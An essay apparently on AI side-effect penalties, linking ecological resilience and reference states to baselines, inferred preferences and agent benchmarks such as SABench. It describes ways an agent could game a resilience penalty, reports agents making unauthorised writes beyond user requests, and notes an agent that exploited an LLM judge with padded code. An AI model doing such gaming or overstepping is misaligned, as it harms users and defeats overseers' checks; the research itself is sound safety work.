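For the lake, let K be every state with x below 0.7, let the shocks add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and let T be 10. At a = 0.5 the lake recovers from all four shocks. At a = 0.6 it recovers from only the two smaller ones. The deviation is therefore 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, while the state has moved by 0.12.

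The agent is idle during the test, so it gets no credit for repairs that it would have to keep making. Taking the maximum separately for each shock also prevents the agent from offsetting a lost ability to survive droughts with better recovery from floods.

The simulation is the hard part because it has to be accurate far from normal conditions, where the threshold lies and there are few records. A model that fits every ordinary day in a lake's history could still put the threshold in the wrong place. The method also requires many runs. If the true recovery probability is near one half, measuring a loss of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 800 independent runs of each copy for each shock, and the agent needs a new estimate for every action it considers.

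"By itself" also needs a definition. An ecologist would exclude the work of the lake's managers. Almost nothing in an office recovers without people, but if the simulated recovery includes the staff, the agent can create extra repair work for them without a penalty, as long as they finish it by time T. Limiting the staff hours that a simulated recovery may use would help, though somebody has to set the limit.

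### How an agent could game it

The obvious weakness is that the measure covers only the shocks on its list. If a ranch's list included heavy grazing but not drought, an agent could let the drought-resistant grasses die out to raise yields and receive no penalty. A long list helps, but training would still favour damage that the listed shocks don't reveal.

The list of shocks must also be fixed before the agent starts. If a program built the list from recent records, an agent that put out every small fire would make fire look rare, and fire might drop off the list just as the forest became less able to survive it.

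A more capable agent could install a program that forces the system back into K after every disturbance. The agent is idle in the simulation, but the program keeps running, so its repairs count as natural recovery. The program might also undo changes that people made on purpose. Removing everything the agent ever built from the simulation would exclude these repairs, but it would also remove the flood barrier that people asked for.

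An "idle" baseline misses the lost ability to recover when people have come to rely on the agent. In the accounts office whose staff stopped checking invoices, nobody would catch a burst of errors in either copy, so the penalty would be zero. Only a never-deployed baseline would show the loss.

Finally, the measure has a ceiling. Once the agent has tipped the lake so far that it recovers from none of the shocks, the deviation is 1, and further pollution doesn't increase the penalty. The designer would need a second penalty for damage beyond that point, perhaps one based on reachability, since more pollution makes the lake harder for anyone to restore.

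### Which resilience, and of what

Even with a perfect simulator, a designer would have to choose among measures that give different results, none of which is the single correct one. Raising the inflow from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the model lake's return rate by 22% and its safety margin by 44%. It cuts a third measure, the height of the hill between the valleys, by 78%. We get this height by adding up the lake's tendency to return at every point from the clear state to the threshold. The height largely determines how long the lake can withstand constant small fluctuations, whereas the safety margin determines whether it survives one large storm. In the African grasslands, engineering resilience could stay high while ecological resilience fell, so a designer who measured only engineering resilience might not detect the loss.

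Resilience also can't replace a reference state, because measuring it requires one. In the lake example, K contained every state with x below 0.7. If the designer had drawn the line at 0.6, the deviation would be 1. The lake at the higher inflow would fail every test, because even its undisturbed clear state is at 0.62. If the line were at 1.6, the turbid state would count as acceptable and the deviation would be 0. The same change therefore scores 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on where the line is drawn. In a system that drifts, K would have to move too, perhaps by following the dynamic regimes that ecologists derive from undisturbed sites.

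A damaged system can be very resilient. At a = 0.6, the turbid lake is about 0.7 from the threshold, compared with 0.28 for the clear one, and its return rate is 0.87, compared with 0.72. The turbid lake is therefore harder to push out of its state and recovers faster from small disturbances. An agent rewarded for resilience in general would score higher by tipping the clear lake into the turbid state and keeping it there. The proposed penalty avoids this because it measures recovery to a region that somebody has specified, but its usefulness then depends on which region they chose.

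Scheffer and colleagues describe a case where the choice is not obvious. In parts of Botswana and Tanzania, woodland spread for a few decades from the 1890s because a cattle plague and elephant hunting had removed most of the animals that eat young trees. Once the trees were grown, grazing animals could not clear them. People and dense herds of elephants have since been destroying the woodland, and it probably won't return unless the herds shrink again. Woodland and open grassland are both self-sustaining there. If a designer set K from the conditions on the agent's first day, the agent would defend either woodland or grassland, depending on the decade in which it started.

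## Deciding which reference state deserves protection

An agent that preserves the state it started in treats a record of the past as a goal. A reference state can describe what would have happened without the agent or what people want to keep, but one state rarely serves both purposes well. Ecologists use references in both ways. In a before-after-control-impact study, they use the control lake only to measure background change, so its condition need not be desirable. The undisturbed reference in the Water Framework Directive also sets a goal, because member states have to bring their waters close to it.

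### The default and the goal

In a comment on Vika's 2020 post about baselines, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should also take into account how good the baseline is. The agent ought to depart from a default in which a car hits a pedestrian, but it ought to be penalised for changing a good default. Vika replied that the baseline is only meant to show "what happens by default", which filters out effects that the agent did not cause. A designer usually needs human input about the particular environment to specify what should happen, and impact measures are meant to work without that input.

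AdamShimi felt that killing someone by doing nothing differs from doing nothing when nobody dies as a result, and wondered whether impact measures could reflect that difference. Vika suspected that this intuition came largely from the word "killing". If a person dies while the agent is not deployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

Comparing the outcome with the inaction baseline is a reasonable way to identify what the agent caused. But once the designer penalizes every deviation from that baseline, the agent has a reason to stay near it, so the baseline starts to work as a target. Suppose a clinic's records contain 30 wrong drug-allergy entries that the staff would never have noticed. An agent that corrects all 30 while doing another job ends up 30 entries away from the baseline, as far as an agent that introduces 30 new errors. Reachability measures don't separate the two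 either, because they penalize reversible changes lightly, whether those changes are corrections or errors.

### Restoring, accepting or steering a changed ecosystem

Ecologists have argued about the same choice for places that no longer resemble their past. Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2009), in *Novel ecosystems*, distinguished hybrid ecosystems, which keep some of their original features, from novel ones, which have different species, interactions and functions. They argued that conservationists would have to revise norms built around historical communities. A manager who accepts this can ask what a changed forest is good for, as well as how far it is from its old state.

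Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014) objected in *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* that nobody had identified clear ecological thresholds beyond which restoration becomes impossible. Money or politics often stops a restoration, and the label "novel ecosystem" can hide that by suggesting that restoration is impossible. They also feared that companies would use the label to avoid paying for repairs.

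This objection seems strong where the label determines who pays for restoration. If a mining company can have its site declared novel, the site loses its historical reference and the company no longer has to restore it. The objection is weaker against the observation that some places have changed a great deal and managers need goals for them. A manager can accept that a wetland will not recover within any available budget without claiming that recovery is ecologically impossible.

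*Resist-accept-direct (RAD)*, a report for the US National Park Service (Schuurman, Hawkins Hoffman and colleagues, 2020), sets out a framework that makes the choice explicit but leaves it to park managers. They can resist a change by maintaining or restoring earlier conditions, accept it by not intervening, or direct it towards new conditions that they prefer.

In the framework's terms, the Park Service chose resistance in 2023, when it decided to replant sequoia seedlings in parts of Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks. The fires of 2020 and 2021 had killed so many mature trees there that managers doubted the groves would regrow. Opponents wanted the Park Service to accept the outcome, partly because much of the land is legally protected wilderness and partly because some ecologists thought enough seedlings were already coming up. Planting species suited to a hotter climate would have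 been a way to direct the change. A forecast of natural regrowth could settle whether the groves would recover without replanting, but not whether people should plant trees in a protected wilderness.

The AI baselines correspond loosely to two of these options, though this is an inference. A starting-state baseline makes the agent resist change, and an inaction baseline makes it accept change. No standard baseline makes the agent direct change, because that requires somebody to describe the condition they want.

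### Reading preferences from the starting state

Some AI researchers think the present state already contains much of that description. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been acting, they have already arranged it to suit themselves. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that somebody has been avoiding it.

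Their algorithm turns this into an inference about one person, Alice:

1. It considers possible preferences θ, which are weights on features such as the number of broken vases.
2. For each θ, it simulates how Alice would have acted before the robot arrived. She chooses almost at random between options of similar value and nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the histories h that end in the state the robot observes, s₀.
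4. It looks for the θ that makes this state most probable.

In symbols, the algorithm maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_h p(h | θ)

Suppose Alice would break the vase on 20% of her trips across the room if she didn't care about it, and would never break it if she did. If she didn't care, the chance of the vase surviving ten trips would be 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the robot started with even odds, seeing the vase intact after ten trips would raise its confidence that Alice cares to 90%.

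Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others in small grid worlds. One agent followed only the task reward. Another also received a penalty for any change from the starting state's features. A third used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a vase near the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
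| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, which the task reward omits | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never had reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the second test, the agent with the penalty for change broke the train at once so that it would stay where it was. The battery test is the most relevant to good side effects. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discouraged it. The inference method used the fact that one battery was gone and the train was still running to infer that Alice wanted it to run.

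### What the inference assumes

The method works only when people have caused the conditions they value. Shah and colleagues give the counterexample of oxygen, which everyone needs but nobody put in the air, so the algorithm would infer no preference for it. Most of what ecologists protect wasn't created by people either, and a remote wetland may matter a great deal to people who have never altered it. The last row of the table shows a smaller version of the problem, since an intact vase is evidence of care only if Alice could easily have broken it. When the robot wasn't told where Alice had started, it considered more routes she might have taken, including some past the vase, and it then avoided the vase.

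For an existing state to be evidence of what people want, they must also have had the time and power to change what they disliked. Suppose a tenant's window has been broken for 30 weeks, and a robot starts with even odds that the tenant wants it mended. The robot assumes that a tenant who wants it mended has a 10% chance of arranging the repair each week. The chance that such a tenant's window would still be broken after 30 weeks is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the robot becomes about 96% sure that the tenant doesn't mind. But if only the landlord can order repairs and refuses to, the broken window is no evidence about the tenant's wishes, and the robot should have kept its even odds.

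The same weakness appears in one of the experiments, set in an orchard, where Alice has put two apples in a basket and the robot should infer that she wants more. If the robot assumes she has been working for much longer than she has, it concludes that she can't care much about apples, or she would have picked more. Whenever the method overestimates how much a person could have done, it treats what they left undone as something they don't care about.

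There is also only one Alice. A real building reflects the wishes of whoever paid for it. If its only entrance has steps, the algorithm might correctly infer that the owners did not care about a ramp, and wheelchair users would leave no trace in the state because they never got in. An unjust arrangement can be very well optimised for the people who control it. (A degraded lake can also be highly resilient, so persistence is no better evidence of value than design.)

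Finally, the robot needs a model of how its surroundings behave and a set of features to consider. Without the model, it can't infer whether people arranged something or it happened by itself. Shah and colleagues supplied both the model and the features by hand. They described the assumption that a robot would have these as unrealistic, but expected later work to relax it.

### When change is welcome

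Penalising all change requires a further assumption. Lindner and colleagues describe impact penalties as a coarse approximation that relies on Shah and colleagues' premise that a large change will probably make the world worse if people have already arranged it well.

A room with ten switches shows when the assumption holds. If nine are set the way people want, flipping one at random does harm 90% of the time. If only three are, it does harm 30% of the time, and a penalty on flipping switches mostly preserves mistakes. The assumption is therefore less reliable the more neglected a place is. Even in the neglected room, an agent that doesn't know which switches are wrong has no good reason to flip them.

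The size of a change can also be a poor guide to its value. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction gives off 10 tonnes of oxygen and another gives off 2 tonnes of poison for the same output. The controller would choose the poison because its penalty is smaller. Raising the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because the controller would keep choosing the poison until the penalty was high enough to shut the plant. If the controller found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage that too.

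Inferred preferences can handle some welcome changes, as the battery test showed, but in the orchard test they led a robot with no assigned task to pick apples because it inferred that Alice wanted them. Shah and colleagues doubted whether this is desirable, since a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set. Alice instructs the robot to change the present state, which her inferred preferences usually favour. The experiments simply added her instructions and inferred preferences together with an adjustable weight.

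Asking Alice would avoid much of this guesswork. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could report conflicts to her, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high impact penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. In the clinic, the agent could list the 30 suspect allergies and let a doctor decide. The list would be useful even if the agent were wrong about some of the entries.

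### Permission instead of a natural baseline

A more direct approach is to state what the agent may change. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, called SABench, does this for its 201 office tasks. It records each successful change, or *write*, with the tool, the action, the item affected, the fields changed and whether anyone outside the office could see it. It then computes

unauthorised writes = W \ (A ∪ B)

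W is the set of writes the agent made, and A is the set of writes the request permits. B allows one piece of bookkeeping, marking an email as read after the agent has dealt with it. The backslash removes everything in A or B from W.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and the office also has an open ticket about the same problem. Four of the 11 models replied to the client and then commented on the ticket. The reply is in A but the comment is not, so these runs met the goal but contained an unauthorised write.

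Ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description, raise the overall rates of unauthorised writes, which are 15.2% for all runs and 12.8% for runs that met the goal. For these requests, A is empty because the agent should ask first, and every run counts as having met the goal because the benchmark sets none. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and contained an unauthorised write. The rate among the other successful runs is 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent completes a task but also makes an unauthorised write. The rate over all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, though newer models may behave differently.

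Judging changes by permission removes the need to forecast what would have happened without the agent. It also allows welcome changes of any size, if somebody has approved them. A user who wants an archive emptied can say so, and the agent is not penalized for emptying it.

Writing the list is hard. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely say what is off limits, so an agent has to infer it from context. Testers who put the limits in the prompt instead measure whether the agent can match its actions to a list. SABench avoids that problem by hiding A from the agent, but people can still disagree about A. Three people who had not built the benchmark judged 106 possible writes and reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark in 72 cases and allowed a write that the benchmark had flagged in the remaining six.

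Asking for confirmation reduces the violations but also lowers the success rate. On a harder subset of 115 tasks, an instruction to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named cut GPT-5.4's violation rate from 18.3% to 5.2%, while its success rate fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Success fell partly because the test has no simulated user to answer the agent's questions. If a real person replied, the agent could often finish the job.

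### Non-compliance and harm

SABench counts breaches of permission but does not estimate the damage. It does label writes visible to outsiders, which distinguishes an email to the wrong customer from an internal comment. About half of the runs with violations included a write visible to outsiders. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses two scales from 1 to 10, one for how far an agent went beyond its mandate and one for the consequences. Separate scales are sensible because how far an agent oversteps does not determine how much damage it does.

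Comparing states gives a different partial measure. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, describe each simulated office or shop as a large nested table and compare its final contents with a prepared target. If T entries should change and M_b entries changed that should have stayed the same, the misbehaviour rate is

R_b = M_b / T

A run passes only if every required change is present and R_b is zero. The benchmark ignores entries such as timestamps, which don't affect whether the result is correct.

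Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel one session of a weekly meeting, and the agent also cancels the other 51 sessions that year. A permission check counts one unauthorised write. If the calendar stores each session as a separate entry, R_b is 51, which better reflects the scale of the damage. R_b would be 1 if the calendar stored the series as a single entry, so the score still depends on how the table is designed.

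The reverse can also happen. An agent might cancel a meeting by mistake, notify 40 people, and then restore the meeting. If the table doesn't hold the notifications, its final state is correct, but a log of the agent's writes still contains the cancellation.

A permission list also has a default, because anything not on it must stay as it is. An agent that processes housing applications is not allowed to correct an unfair rejection unless somebody has authorised corrections. That restraint is probably right for an agent whose judgement nobody has checked, but it leaves the rejected applicant in the same position as the inaction baseline would. Whoever writes the list may also benefit from the rejection. A permission list makes it clear who decided what to protect, which a natural baseline tends to hide, but people who had no part in the decision still need a way to appeal it.

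### Permission when other people are at work

SABench checks its goals by replaying the agent's writes on a copy of the initial state. This makes every verdict reproducible, but it assumes that nobody else changed anything. Suppose a user authorises an agent to move a review to 11 o'clock in a free room, and a colleague books the room for the same hour while the agent is working. The move is still on the list of authorised changes, and a replay on the original calendar shows no conflict, although two groups now have the same room.

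Much current testing would miss side effects even if nothing but the agent changed the environment. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) passes a run if the agent makes all the required changes, even if it also makes others. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own checks and reports a search of the agents' logs for unrequested writes. When the task was only to provide information, the terminal agent made such writes in 9 of 465 cases. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) can list forbidden effects that fail a run outright, but it freezes each task's environment and replays it.

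Froger and colleagues' simulated smartphone does change during the task. Their checker requires the agent to use each writing tool exactly as often as the prepared solution does, so an agent that sends one message too many fails. But the checker only judges the task as a whole and doesn't score side effects separately. An agent trained with an early version of the checker also learned to exploit it by filling its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging them to accept empty answers. The researchers stopped this in later runs by adding a check on style.

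*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds outside events to existing tasks and records their effects separately from the agent's own changes. It also distinguishes a change in what the user wants from a change in how the agent can provide it. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the checker checks for the new time. If the room becomes unavailable, the agent has to find another room, because losing the room does not authorise it to change the time. DynaWeave produces training examples and does not score side effects, but a permission system for a busy office would need to make the same distinction.

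Wainwright and Eckersley's SafeLife (2019) scores side effects in a world that changes by itself. This was possible because they could rerun each board without the agent and had decided in advance that green patterns mattered. No benchmark for language-model agents appears to combine a changing world with a separate score for side effects. Building one would require a log of who changed what, permissions that lapse when circumstances change, and a second run without the agent to estimate the size of any harm, and someone would still have to choose which harms to count.
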